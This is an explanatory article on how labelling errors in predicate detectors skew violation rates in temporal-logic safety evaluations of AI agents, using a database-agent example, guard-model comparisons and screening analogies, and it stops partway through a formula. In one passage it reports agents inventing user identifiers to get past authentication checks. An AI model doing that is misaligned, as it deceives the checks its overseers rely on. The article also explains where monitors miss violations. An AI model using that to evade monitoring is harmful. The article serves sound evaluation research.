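# How errors in predicate detectors bias measured violation rates in agent safety evaluations

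## What is being measured when an agent's behaviour is checked against a rule over time?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to take actions such as querying databases, reading files and sending messages, choosing each step based on the result of the last one. Developers and outside evaluators test agents for safety by giving them many tasks, recording every run and counting the runs in which the agent broke a rule. They usually report the result as a single number, the violation rate. Many of the rules concern the order of events. For example, deleting a database table can be routine if a human has already approved it and a serious breach if not, so an evaluator needs the rest of the run to judge the deletion.

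Several recent systems check such rules in two stages. First, a detector labels each step of the recorded run, or trace, with yes-or-no facts called predicates, such as "a human approved the deletion". The detector may be a language model, a trained classifier or a few lines of code. Then a program checks the labels against a formula that states when the predicates may or must hold. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) describes one such system, TRAC, designed for auditing AI products from the outside. Temporal logic, the family of notations for these formulas, is the most common formal basis in the field. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) found it in 13 of the 38 studies it reviewed on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe agent behaviour.

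### One trace, three rules

An agent that manages a company's database might have three rules. It must never read a credential outside its sandbox, the closed-off area where it may work freely. It must not delete a production table before a human has approved. It must eventually close every incident it opens. Here is an invented run of six steps, with the labels a perfect detector would return.

| Step | Raw log | Predicates that hold |
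|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent opens incident 412 | incident opened |
| 2 | Agent reads a configuration file inside the sandbox | none |
| 3 | Operator's message: the old orders table can go | human approved the deletion |
| 4 | Agent drops the table from the production database | production table deleted |
| 5 | Agent counts the remaining tables | none |
| 6 | Agent posts a summary and stops | none |

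These rules can be written with just three operators from linear temporal logic, which computer scientists have used since the 1970s to state how programs should behave over time. "G p" (globally) means that p holds now and at every later step. "F q" (finally) means that q holds now or at some later step. "p W q" (weak until) means that p holds at every step before q first holds, or at every step if q never holds. A formula that combines these operators with predicates expresses a temporal property. The following table shows the rules and their verdicts on the six steps, with p and q standing for different predicates in each row.

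| Rule | Formula | Verdict if the run could go on | Verdict if the run is over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never p (p: reads a credential outside the sandbox) | G (not p) | undecided | satisfied |
| No p before q (p: deletes a production table; q: a human approved) | (not p) W q | satisfied from step 3 | satisfied |
| Every p is eventually followed by q (p: opens an incident; q: closes it) | G (p → F q) | undecided | violated |

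The evaluator repeats this check for every trace. If the check flags 97 of 1,000 traces as violations of the deletion rule, the measured violation rate for that rule is 9.7%.

### When the trace ends before the rule is decided

The last two columns differ because linear temporal logic, in its original form, describes infinite sequences, while every recorded run is finite. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes, gives the usual way to judge a run still in progress. The verdict is "satisfied" if every possible continuation would satisfy the formula, "violated" if every possible continuation would break it, and "undecided" otherwise. Later events in the run cannot change a verdict of "satisfied" or "violated".

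The running rules differ in which of these three values they can take. A single forbidden read settles the credential rule as violated, but no finite stretch of good behaviour can settle it as satisfied. An unapproved deletion permanently violates the deletion rule, and an approval permanently satisfies it. The incident rule never gets a definite verdict, because the agent might still close every open incident, or might open another and abandon it. An evaluator who counted only definite violations would therefore report a violation rate of zero for that rule, whatever the agent did.

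Finite-trace semantics removes the problem by treating the last recorded step as the end of the run. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026), a framework for scoring how well agents follow procedures, defines "finally q" as false when no remaining step contains q, and judges "eventually" rules only after the run is over. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling...* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gets much the same result by adding a final state that repeats forever and contains no tool events.

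The drawback is that an interrupted run now looks the same as a negligent one. Elkoussy and Perez capped their agents at between 20 and 60 tool calls, depending on task difficulty. Under a cap of 60, an agent that would have closed its incident at call 61 counts as a violator. That may be appropriate for some purposes, but the choice of cap changes the violation rate even when every label is correct.

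### Why evaluators split the work

An alternative is to give a language model the whole trace and the rule in plain English and ask for a verdict. Alamdari and colleagues found that such judges become less accurate as the relevant events get further apart and as the number of rules and predicates grows. Their verdicts can also change with the wording of the trace. Fu and colleagues edited the text of 800 runs without changing any actions. They appended a claim that the run had been secure or insecure, condensed the log, or deleted the agent's reasoning. At least one of these edits flipped the judge's security label in 25.4% of the runs. The formula-based verdicts never changed, because their predicates were string comparisons and file checks that the edits could not affect. If a language model labelled the predicates instead, such edits could change the formula-based verdicts too.

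Speed is another reason for the split. In tests by Fu et al., one formula check took about 0.3 seconds, against 37 to 59 seconds for the language-model judge. TRAC also returns the steps at which the formula's state changed, so a reviewer can find the label behind a verdict and dispute it.

Detecting predicates separately from checking the formula is attractive mainly because it allows a guarantee. Alamdari and colleagues prove that when TRAC returns "violated", no continuation of the run could satisfy the formula, and that when it returns "satisfied", no continuation could violate it. The theorem assumes a perfect detector, one that never assigns a wrong predicate or omits a relevant one. The separation therefore removes mistakes in reasoning about order, but the verdict still depends on the labels being correct.

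### Which predicates can be read from the log

Some labels carry almost no risk of error. Elkoussy and Perez record each step as a tool name, its arguments, its result and its position in the run, and most of their predicates use only these fields. They test whether the agent called a given tool, with given arguments, how many times, and before or after which other tool. For the database agent, code can detect a command that drops a table, or a file path outside the sandbox, just as reliably.

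Other labels need interpretation. Approval given through a form that names the table is a field in the log, but if it comes as a chat message, a person or a program has to decide whether "fine by me" was an approval, and of what. The answer may be several messages back, so Alamdari and colleagues let the detector see the history of the run as well as the current step. Deciding whether a file contains a credential can also take judgement.

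AgentLTL allows for such cases through "open predicates", yes-or-no functions that the user supplies. These may be ordinary code, but even deterministic code can give wrong answers. One open predicate in the AgentLTL experiments tests whether every identifier, file path and number in an agent's answer had appeared in some tool output, as a proxy for whether the evidence supports the answer. It accepted 20.9% of answers. A language-model judge, asked directly whether the trace supported every claim, accepted 6.4%. Neither figure can be taken as the true rate, and the gap between them makes it unlikely that both are close to it.

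Even a predicate that looks exact may be true when the fact it is meant to represent is false. Dantas and colleagues give "authentication must precede data access" as a typical ordering rule, and a call to an authentication tool is easy to detect. But they also report a study in which agents invented user identifiers to get past authentication checks. In such a case, a predicate that tests only for the call could be true even though the agent had not identified a real user.

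The log may not record enough to show whether the agent broke a rule. In one example from Fu and colleagues, an agent runs a script with a harmless name. The script creates a forbidden directory and a later step deletes it, but the tool log contains only the call to the script. When the team removed all observations of the agent's environment and kept the tool events, 47% of security labels changed. All labels changed for attacks hidden in a tool's own code, and none changed for attacks that planted instructions in the text a tool returned. An evaluator whose agent uses only trusted tools should therefore expect far fewer labels to change.

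### Sensitivity, false positive rate, specificity and precision

Of the 1,000 traces described earlier, 97 were flagged under the deletion rule. Suppose reviewers read all 1,000, make no mistakes, and find 50 real violations.

| | Real violation | No violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 57 | 97 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 893 | 903 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The true violation rate is 5%, a little over half the measured 9.7%. Four further numbers describe the errors.

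- Sensitivity is the share of real violations that the evaluation flags: 40 of 50, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of innocent traces that it flags: 57 of 950, or 6%.
- Specificity is one minus the false positive rate: 94%.
- Precision, which epidemiologists call positive predictive value, is the share of flagged traces that are real violations: 40 of 97, or 41%.

Precision depends heavily on how common violations are. If only 10 of the 1,000 traces had broken the rule, the same sensitivity and false positive rate would produce about 67 flags, of which 8 would be correct, a precision of 12%. A precision figure from one set of tasks therefore does not carry over to another.

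All four rates can be measured for single steps as well as for whole traces. A detector that catches 95% of the steps on which a human approved something does not necessarily give 95% sensitivity on traces, because the verdict on a trace depends on many labels.

Machine-learning papers usually call sensitivity "recall" and pair it with precision. Fu and colleagues compared their security verdicts with those of the rule-based checkers in AgentDojo, an earlier benchmark, and reported 91.6% recall and 97.3% precision. Recall and precision alone do not determine the false positive rate, but combined with the reported accuracy of 95.2%, they imply a rate of about 2%.

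### Wrong labels, wrong formulas and wrong scenarios

A violation rate can be wrong because of detector error, where the formula is right but a label is wrong, or for reasons unrelated to the detector. Suppose the detector misses the operator's approval at step 3 of the invented run. Step 4 then looks like a deletion without approval, so the deletion rule is marked as violated even though the agent behaved properly.

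A formula can misstate the rule even when every label is correct. AgentLTL has a predicate, Before(a, b), which is true when the first call to a precedes the first call to b and false if either call never happens. An evaluator who used it to write the deletion rule as "approval before deletion" would flag every trace in which the agent deleted nothing. The formulas in the table above can also misstate a rule. Under "(not p) W q", one approval permits every later deletion, which is too lenient if the company wanted a separate approval for each table. Under "G (p → F q)", closing a different incident would satisfy the requirement to close incident 412. Elkoussy and Perez address the second problem by checking the formula separately for each item, but an evaluator has to recognise that the rule needs this.

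Such mistakes are common enough to matter. Fu and colleagues had an AI agent write 956 formulas describing successful task completion, then revised 128 of them after manual spot checks, mostly because the formulas were too strict. Formulas can also be too lenient, and Dantas and colleagues warn that a checker using a wrong formula can report an unsafe plan as safe.

Whether validation catches a bad formula depends on what the reviewers look at. Alamdari and colleagues used the verdicts their own monitor produced from perfect labels as ground truth. This isolates detector error but cannot reveal a formula that misstates the rule. Reviewers who read whole traces against the rule in plain words would catch both kinds of error, but they would have to go back to the labels to tell them apart.

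Even when the labels and the formula are correct, the measured violation rate can mislead if the test scenarios do not represent real use. Running more of the same scenarios does not reduce this sampling error, unlike the chance variation that comes from having a limited number of traces. Dantas and colleagues note that most of the studies they reviewed used static or sandboxed tasks, while real deployments are open-ended. Security benchmarks are often unrepresentative on purpose. Fu and colleagues let an attacking agent revise each attack up to 18 times, tried the results on three models and kept the version that worked best. In one test configuration, 93.8% of the finished attacks later succeeded against one of those models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. That rate is a fair measure of how the model copes with attacks tuned partly against itself, but it is little help in estimating how often the same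 agent would do harm in a month of ordinary database work.

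## How do errors on single steps become wrong verdicts on whole traces?

A detector that labels 99% of steps correctly can give the correct verdict on far fewer than 99% of traces. The share depends on the rule, the length of the trace, and whether the detector's mistakes tend to fall in the same traces.

For each predicate, the detector has a step sensitivity, s, and a step false positive rate, f. The first calculations below assume that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake on one label does not change the probability of a mistake on another. This assumption is often unrealistic, and calculations later in this section do not make it.

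### The credential rule: one false label is enough

If a run of T steps contains no credential read outside the sandbox, the evaluation reaches the right verdict only when the detector avoids a false label at every step. The probability of that is (1 − f)^T, so

trace false positive rate = 1 − (1 − f)^T.

| Step false positive rate | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 86.6% |
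| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 18.1% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% |

When the share of clean traces falsely flagged is small, it is close to the step false positive rate f times the number of steps T. An evaluator who wants to flag no more than 1% of clean 50-step traces therefore needs a step false positive rate of about 0.02%, or one false label in 5,000 steps. An agent that takes more steps will also be falsely flagged more often, even if it behaves just as well.

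Now suppose that k of the T steps really do contain a forbidden read. The trace escapes only if the detector misses all k of them and makes no false report on the other steps:

trace sensitivity = 1 − (1 − s)^k × (1 − f)^(T − k).

With a step sensitivity of 80% and no false positives, the evaluation catches 80% of traces that contain one forbidden read, 96% of those with two and 99.2% of those with three, because each additional read gives the detector another chance to flag the trace.

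False positives also raise trace sensitivity, but not usefully. If a trace has one forbidden read in 50 steps, a step false positive rate of 1% raises trace sensitivity from 80% to 88%. In the additional cases, the detector missed the forbidden read and flagged a harmless step instead. The verdict on the trace is correct, but a reviewer who opened the flagged step would find nothing wrong.

### The deletion rule: errors about approval work in both directions

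Suppose a compliant trace has one approval followed by one deletion, and the detector finds 95% of deletions and 90% of approvals. If it finds the deletion but misses the approval, the labelled trace shows a deletion without approval. This happens with probability 0.95 × 0.10, so missed approvals alone cause false violations in 9.5% of such traces. In another 0.5%, the detector misses both events and the verdict is still correct.

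This rate depends on how many approvals the detector has a chance to see, not on the length of the run. If the operator approves twice before the deletion, the detector has to miss both messages for the run to be wrongly flagged, and the rate falls to about 1%. A compliant run with no deletion cannot be flagged this way, so the rate for a whole test set depends on how many runs contain an approved deletion.

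False reports of approval do the opposite damage. Suppose the agent deletes a table that nobody approved, after 20 earlier steps, and the detector wrongly sees an approval at 1% of those steps. An operator's "fine by me" about some other matter could be enough. The evaluation catches the violation only if the detector finds the deletion and reports no approval before it:

0.95 × 0.99^20 ≈ 78%.

Without false approvals, trace sensitivity would be 95%. A step error rate of 1% therefore makes the evaluation miss almost one in five of the violations it would otherwise have caught. With 100 steps before the deletion, trace sensitivity would be only 35%. Under this rule, a long run-up to the deletion leads to missed violations, rather than the false alarms that long runs produce under the credential rule.

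A detector can also cause a compliant trace to be flagged by falsely reporting a deletion at a step before the approval. This is probably the smaller problem for the database agent, because code can recognise a command that drops a table.

### The incident rule: position in the run matters

The evaluator judges the incident rule at the end of the run. If the detector finds 95% of openings and 90% of closings, a compliant run with one incident gets a false violation with probability 0.95 × 0.10, again 9.5%. A falsely reported closing hides a real violation. If an incident stays open for the last 30 steps and the detector has a 1% chance of falsely reporting a closing at each step, trace sensitivity is 0.95 × 0.99^30, or about 70%.

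A false report of an opening is most likely to cause a wrong verdict late in the run. Early on, a real closing will probably follow and satisfy the formula, but after the last real closing there is none left to do so. If ten steps remain at that point and the detector falsely reports an opening on 1% of steps, the evaluation flags 9.6% of compliant traces for this reason alone. A run with no incidents has no real closings, so a false opening at any step can cause a wrong verdict, as under the credential rule.

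The simple formula G (p → F q) can hold even when the detector misses some closings, because any detected closing after the last opening satisfies it. Checking the formula separately for each incident, as Elkoussy and Perez's method does, requires a detected closing for every incident, which makes the verdict more sensitive to label errors. If a run opens and closes five incidents, and each has an independent 9.5% chance of a false violation, the evaluation flags 39% of such compliant runs. An evaluator who tightens a formula to match the rule may therefore also need a better detector.

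### Which way an error pushes the verdict

These results follow from a general rule about polarity, the role a predicate plays in a formula. We find a predicate's polarity by rewriting "p → q" as "(not p) or q" and moving every "not" inward until it stands directly in front of a predicate. When it is true, a predicate that then appears only without "not" helps satisfy the formula, while one that appears only with "not" helps break it.

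| Role of the predicate | In the running rules | Effect of a missed label | Effect of a false label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps to satisfy | human approved; incident closed | can create a false violation | can hide a real violation |
| Helps to break | credential read; table deleted; incident opened | can hide a real violation | can create a false violation |

The rule holds because "and", "or" and the temporal operators G, F and W are monotone, meaning that if part of the formula becomes true at more steps, the whole formula cannot change from true to false. An additional approval label, for example, can change a verdict from "violated" to "satisfied" but never the reverse. If an evaluator makes the approval detector stricter, so that it drops some approval labels and adds none, every verdict that changes will therefore change from "satisfied" to "violated".

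In some formulas, the same predicate can contribute to both violations and compliance. Suppose the company adds a requirement that the agent eventually carry out every deletion a human approves. A missed deletion label can now hide a violation of the original rule or create a false violation of the new one, so the evaluator cannot tell the direction of the error from the formula alone.

Polarity determines the direction in which a single error could change the verdict, but not whether it does. For example, if the detector misses an approval, the verdict doesn't change if the agent never deletes a table.

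### When errors repeat

There are good reasons to doubt that a detector's errors are independent across steps, though assuming so simplifies the arithmetic. A language model detector that labels a dummy key in a configuration file as a real credential will probably repeat the error whenever the file appears. In runs that never touch the file, it may label every step correctly.

For the credential rule, the evaluation flags a clean trace if the detector makes at least one false report anywhere in it. Without any assumption about how errors cluster, probability theory gives only these limits:

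largest step rate ≤ trace false positive rate ≤ sum of the step rates (capped at one).

If a detector has a 1% false positive rate on each step, its false positive rate on 50-step traces can be anywhere from 1% to 50%. It is 1% if the detector mislabels every step in one clean trace out of 100 and no steps in the others. It is 50% if no trace contains more than one error, and 39.5% if errors on different steps are independent.

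Even in a less extreme case, clustering can greatly change the share of traces flagged. Suppose that one clean trace in ten contains something that looks like a credential, and that the detector errs on 10% of the steps in those traces and never errs in the others. Its average step false positive rate is still 1%, but it flags only 9.9% of clean 50-step traces, about a quarter of the share it would flag if its errors were independent. A test on individual steps drawn at random would give this detector the same score as one with independent errors.

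Clustering also lowers trace sensitivity. With three forbidden reads and a step sensitivity of 80%, independent errors give a trace sensitivity of 99.2%. If the detector either recognises all three reads or misses all three, perhaps because they involve the same file, trace sensitivity falls to 80%, since the repeated reads give the detector no extra chance to catch the violation.

The deletion rule's 9.5% trace false positive rate also becomes a range, from 5% to 10%, depending on how often the detector misses the approval and the deletion in the same trace. If the detector's success in finding the deletion is independent of false approvals, the 78% trace sensitivity can range from 76% to 94%, depending on how the false approvals cluster. Step accuracy therefore does not determine trace accuracy, even when the evaluator knows the rule and the length of every run.

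### How false positives accumulate in medical screening

Breast cancer screening has very large data sets on the same problem. Each mammogram of a healthy woman carries a small risk of a false-positive recall, where the clinic calls her back for more tests and finds no cancer. Her risk of at least one such recall over many years corresponds to the trace false positive rate of the credential rule.

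The American data fit the independence formula well. *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening* (Ho, Bissell and colleagues, 2022) analysed almost 3 million examinations of about 900,000 women. The table compares its ten-year risk estimates with the risks that the per-examination rates would imply if recalls were independent.

| Screening programme | False-positive recalls per examination | At least one in 10 years, estimated | At least one in 10 years, if independent |
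|---|---|---|---|
| Digital mammography, every year | 8.2% | 56.3% | 57.5% |
| Tomosynthesis (3D mammography), every year | 6.8% | 49.6% | 50.6% |
| Digital mammography, every two years | 9.5% | 38.1% | 39.3% |
| Tomosynthesis, every two years | 8.5% | 35.7% | 35.9% |

The comparison is rough. The women had 3.3 examinations on average, so the ten-year figures come from a statistical model, which also adjusts for deaths and cancer diagnoses. The ten-year risk also varies widely with breast density. Among women in their forties who had tomosynthesis every year, it was an estimated 31% for those with almost entirely fatty breasts and 67% for those with extremely dense breasts.

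Finnish data show more clearly what happens when the same people keep getting false positives. Singh, Pitkäniemi and colleagues (2016), in *Cumulative risk of false positive test in relation to breast symptoms*, followed about 414,000 women whom the national programme invited every two years. The false positive rate was 4.1% at the first visit and mostly between 1.4% and 2.2% afterwards. Combining the rates for ten visits as if they were independent gives a cumulative risk of 18.2%. Counting only each woman's first false positive gives 15.9%, and one would expect this lower figure if some women have several false positives and others have none. The cumulative risk was 45.2% for women who had reported a breast lump and 17.2% for the rest.

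Errors probably cluster more strongly across the steps of an agent's run than across the mammograms in these studies, so the studies do not justify assuming independence for agents. Mammograms are a year or two apart, and 699 radiologists read the American ones. The steps of an agent's run may be seconds apart and share much of their text, and the same model usually labels all of them. How much more the errors cluster will vary with the detector and the task.

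### Verdicts that later labels cannot change

Definite verdicts are absorbing, meaning they never change once reached, so a single wrong label can decide the verdict for the whole trace. If the detector falsely reports a credential read at step 2, the trace is judged a violation even if the detector labels the next 200 steps correctly. Under the deletion rule, if the detector falsely reports an approval at step 2, no later deletion counts as a violation.

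Designers can reduce the danger by requiring several labels to agree. *SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) monitors conversations for multi-turn attempts to talk a language model out of its safety training. It defines ten forbidden patterns, and a match with any of them is permanent and raises an alarm. But each pattern requires several observations together, including evidence that the model gave substantive help, so a harmful request alone does not raise an alarm.

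Suppose a pattern needs two labels at the same step, and the detector wrongly assigns each of them 1% of the time. If the errors are independent, a false match occurs at 0.01% of steps. Over 50 steps, requiring both labels reduces the trace false positive rate from 39.5% to 0.5%, though checking ten such patterns could still raise it to 5%. Much of the benefit disappears if one misleading sentence tends to trigger both labels. Requiring both labels also lowers sensitivity. A detector that finds each label 90% of the time finds both only 81% of the time if its misses are independent.

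Another approach is to keep monitoring after a violation. Alamdari and colleagues concede that their basic monitor can be "overly zealous" when labels are noisy, because it treats a violation as permanent. Their variant, TRAC with Reset, resets after each violation and can detect further ones, so it also shows how often an agent broke a rule.

Under the credential rule, a clean 50-step trace with a step false positive rate of 1% will contain half a false violation on average, however strongly the errors cluster. An evaluator who reports violations per 1,000 steps can therefore predict the effect of false labels from the step rate alone. The share of these traces with at least one false violation does depend on clustering and, as shown above, can be anything from 1% to 50%. However, violations per 1,000 steps doesn't measure how many runs contain a violation, because one run with twenty violations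 can add as much to the total as twenty runs with one each.

With counts, an evaluator can also require two apparent violations before flagging a trace. If errors are independent, this reduces the trace false positive rate in the same example from 39.5% to 8.9%. But if the agent read one forbidden credential and step sensitivity is 80%, trace sensitivity falls from 88% to 33%. This makes the two-violation threshold a poor choice for rules where a single breach is serious.

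Resetting after a violation doesn't help with a false approval, because a false approval produces the verdict "satisfied". Resetting after "satisfied" as well would create a new problem for this rule. In the invented six-step run, a monitor that restarted the formula after the approval at step 3 would have no record of that approval and would flag the deletion at step 4.

### What logic can guarantee about a noisy trace

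A related problem arises in monitoring spacecraft and other remote systems, where the record of events may be damaged on its way to the monitor. *What Can We Monitor Over Unreliable Channels?* (Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister, 2021) introduced two concepts for this problem. A property is immune to a type of damage if that damage can never change the verdict. A verdict is trustworthy if it is guaranteed to be correct despite the damage, even if other verdicts on the same property are not.

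*A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) expresses both concepts in a logic called EDMon. It combines temporal operators with operators for what a monitor can determine from the events so far and for how those events may have changed in transmission. The logic has four basic types of damage: a step may appear twice, vanish, swap places with a neighbouring step, or have its contents changed (corruption). The following table applies these definitions to the running rules, using the verdict at the end of the run for the incident rule.

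| Rule | Repeated step | Swapped neighbours | Lost step | Corrupted step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credential rule | no effect | no effect | can hide a violation | can hide or create a violation |
| Deletion rule | no effect | can hide or create a violation | can hide or create a violation | can hide or create a violation |
| Incident rule | no effect | can hide or create a violation | can hide or create a violation | can hide or create a violation |

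If an agent's log records retried calls twice, none of the three verdicts will change. If the log sometimes drops steps but never invents them, the dropped steps reduce sensitivity under the credential rule but cause no false positives at the trace level. A logging system that can swap neighbouring steps, for instance when tools run in parallel, can produce wrong verdicts under the deletion rule.

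Detector errors belong in the last column, because the detector sees the right steps in the right order but attaches wrong labels to some of them. Kauffman and colleagues show that a property immune to one instance of a given type of damage is immune to any number of instances, because if no single change affects the verdict, no series of such changes can. Ferguson and colleagues prove that repeated corruption can turn any finite trace into any other trace of the same length. Together, these results imply that a property immune to corruption must have the same verdict on all traces of equal length, so no rule that distinguishes good runs from bad ones by their contents can be immune.

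The incident rule is a formal exception. Its verdict during a run is always "undecided", so it counts as immune to every type of damage, but this immunity is of no use to an evaluator.

Evaluators can conclude more if they know the maximum number of corrupted steps. Ferguson and colleagues prove that if at most c steps are corrupt, seeing an event at k + c steps guarantees that it really happened at k or more. They also show that no weaker condition on the labels would give the same guarantee. An evaluator who knew that the detector mislabels at most two steps per run could thus treat three reported credential reads as proof of at least one real read. But a report of no reads would not prove that none happened, because the detector may have missed two.

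A second record of the events can help. Another of their theorems covers a monitor that receives a list of events through two channels. The first may have swapped one pair of neighbouring events, and the second may have corrupted one step. If both channels deliver the same list, and the second also rules out the other listed events at each step, the monitor can trust every entry but the last. Neither channel alone would justify this. For the database agent, the two channels might be the server's audit log and the detector's labels, provided that their faults are limited to these kinds.

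In practice, detectors rarely have a firm limit on their errors. A step false positive rate of 1% produces an average of 0.5 false labels per clean 50-step trace, but if errors are independent, 1.4% of these traces will contain three or more. Requiring three reported reads before flagging a trace would therefore make false alarms rare but not impossible, and it would miss most traces with a single real read.

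The main limitation of immunity results for estimating a violation rate is that their definitions contain no probabilities. They establish whether damage can ever change a verdict, but not how likely it is to do so. The credential rule fails the test for corruption whether the detector falsely reports a credential read at one step in a hundred or one in a million. If errors are independent, the false positive rate for a 50-step trace is 39.5% in the first case and 0.005% in the second.

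## How far, and in which direction, do wrong verdicts move the violation rate?

Missed violations lower the measured violation rate and false alarms raise it. Which effect is larger depends on the detector's error rates and on how often the agent really breaks the rule.

From here on, s and f stand for the sensitivity and false positive rate on whole traces, not single steps. If θ (theta) is the true violation rate, then on average

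measured rate = s × θ + f × (1 − θ).

The first term is the share of traces correctly flagged as violations, and the second is the share flagged by mistake. In the earlier example of 1,000 traces, θ was 5%, s was 80% and f was 6%, so the two terms are 4% and 5.7%, which add up to the measured 9.7%.

Subtracting θ gives the bias, which is the rate of false alarms minus the rate of misses:

bias = f × (1 − θ) − (1 − s) × θ.

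An imperfect detector's measured violation rate equals the true rate θ only when θ = f / (f + 1 − s). When violations are rarer than that, false positives outnumber missed violations and the measured rate is too high. When violations are more common, the measured rate is too low. For the detector in the example, the two rates are equal at 23%.

The measured rate also has a floor of f, which the evaluation reports even if the agent never breaks the rule. Under the credential rule, a step false positive rate of 0.1% produced false alarms in 4.9% of clean 50-step traces, so an agent that never broke the rule would seem to break it in about one run in 20. Running more traces would narrow the confidence interval but would not remove this bias.

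### A problem epidemiologists have studied since the 1950s

Bross (1954), in *Misclassification in 2 X 2 Tables*, asked how classification errors affect the conclusions of standard significance tests. Doctors almost never misclassify whether a patient lived or died, but they miss many cases of some diseases and overdiagnose others because a different illness looks similar. Evans, Guttman and colleagues, in *Bayesian Analysis of Binary Data Subject to Misclassification*, credit Bross with showing that observed proportions are generally biased and that correcting them requires both the false-positive and false-negative rates. In one of their examples, 12% of patients are sick. Doctors miss 5% of the sick and diagnose 20% of the healthy as sick, so on average they diagnose 29% of all patients as sick.

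The direction of the bias can change within a single study. Haile and Kronthaler (2025), in *Potential for Bias in Prevalence Estimates when Not Accounting for Test Sensitivity*, describe repeated antibody testing of Swiss schoolchildren during the COVID-19 pandemic. The test had 94% sensitivity and a false positive rate of 0.8%, so its false positives and false negatives cancel out at a prevalence of about 12%. They estimate that the share of children testing positive overstated prevalence by 0.5 percentage points in the first round, when it was 4.0%, and understated it by 5.6 points in the last, when it was 94.5%.

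Haile and Kronthaler reviewed 314 published studies of COVID-19 antibodies and found that about three quarters made no correction for test errors. The omission often did little harm, since antibody tests tend to have very low false positive rates. Among the 122 uncorrected studies that reported both error rates, the expected bias was within one percentage point in 60% and reached 12 points in the worst case.

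*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to language models that grade answers as correct or incorrect. A judge that accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones will overstate accuracy when true accuracy is below 75% and understate it when true accuracy is above 75%.

### Two detectors at different violation rates

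SpecGuard, Li and colleagues' conversation monitor, has no trained components. It uses 52 hand-written text matchers to look for features such as numbered instructions, quantities and refusals. Fixed rules combine the matches into 15 predicates, and ten temporal formulas over those predicates determine the verdict. Four of the formulas cover a single exchange between user and assistant, and the other six cover two consecutive exchanges.

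Li and colleagues compared SpecGuard with four guard models, which are language models trained to recognise unsafe content. One test used SafeDialBench-EN, a set of 3,639 English conversations. The assistant gave an unsafe response in 2,005 of them (55%). Each guard model judged one turn at a time, and a conversation counted as flagged if the model flagged any turn.

SpecGuard flagged 96.9% of the violating conversations and 10.7% of the clean ones. WildGuard-7B, one of the guard models, flagged 48.8% and 0.9%. The zero-bias point, the true violation rate at which missed violations and false flags cancel out, is therefore 78% for SpecGuard and 1.7% for WildGuard.

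Now suppose an evaluator uses each detector on traces with a different true violation rate. For illustration, assume that the detector's sensitivity and false positive rate stay the same, though in practice they may well change.

| True violation rate | SpecGuard: measured rate | SpecGuard: precision | WildGuard-7B: measured rate | WildGuard-7B: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.7% | 0% | 0.9% | 0% |
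| 2% | 12.4% | 16% | 1.9% | 53% |
| 20% | 27.9% | 69% | 10.5% | 93% |
| 55% (as in SafeDialBench-EN) | 58.2% | 92% | 27.3% | 99% |

On the benchmark, SpecGuard's measured violation rate is within about three percentage points of the true rate, while WildGuard's is half the true rate. At a true rate of 2%, SpecGuard's measured rate is six times the true rate, and only 16% of the cases it flags are real violations. WildGuard's measured rate is nearly right at that level because its false flags roughly offset the half of the violations it misses.

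WildGuard's measured rate is close to the true rate here only because 2% is near its zero-bias point, where its errors cancel. In 10,000 traces with 200 violations, it would miss 102 violations and falsely flag 88 compliant traces. At a true rate of 20%, it would miss 1,024 violations and raise 72 false alarms, so the measured rate would be about half the true one. Confirming the measured rate on a mostly compliant agent would not reveal this problem to an evaluator.

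A detector with a low false positive rate can still understate the violation rate if it misses most violations, even when violations are rare. ShieldGemma-2B, another of the guard models, flagged 0.2% of clean conversations but caught only 9.5% of the violating ones. At a true violation rate of 2%, the measured rate would be 0.4%.

Haile and Kronthaler show how to find the range of true rates over which the bias stays within a chosen limit, δ. This range runs from (f − δ) / (f + 1 − s) to (f + δ) / (f + 1 − s), cut off at 0% and 100%. For a limit of one percentage point, the range is 0% to 3.6% for WildGuard and 70% to 85% for SpecGuard.

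WildGuard is therefore the better choice for estimating a rate of around 2%, but not necessarily for finding violations. In the same 10,000 traces, SpecGuard would catch 194 of the 200 violations, but a reviewer would have to read about 1,240 flagged traces to find them. WildGuard would flag only 186 traces, but it would miss 102 violations.

A change that improves a detector on a benchmark can also add mostly false alarms when violations are rare. On SafeDialBench-EN, adding the six two-exchange formulas to the other four let SpecGuard catch 172 more violations with 14 more false alarms, or about 12 violations for each false alarm. At a true violation rate of 2%, the same change would catch about 17 more violations and add 84 false alarms per 10,000 traces.

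Error rates may not carry over between populations. In Li and colleagues' other results, SpecGuard's false positive rate was 10.7% on the English conversations but only 2.8% on the Chinese version of the benchmark, where its sensitivity was 98.4%. With the Chinese error rates, the evaluation with a true rate of 2% would report 4.7%, not 12.4%. An evaluator who borrows error rates from a published benchmark could therefore badly misjudge the size of the bias.

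### Why common accuracy scores do not reveal the bias

Quantification is a branch of machine learning that estimates how common a class is. *Evaluation Measures for Quantification* (2018) explains that, broadly, classification gets worse as the sum of false positives and false negatives grows, while the error in the estimated rate depends on the difference between them. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020) gives an example in which an imperfect classifier produces the correct count of 1,000 positives because its errors cancel, but it calls counting a classifier's positive outputs systematically flawed because such agreement holds only under specific conditions.

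Accuracy is the share of traces with a correct verdict, so it combines both kinds of error in one number. At a true violation rate of 2%, WildGuard would have an accuracy of 98.1%. A detector that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 98.0%, but it would report a violation rate of zero.

F1, the main score in Li and colleagues' comparison, combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

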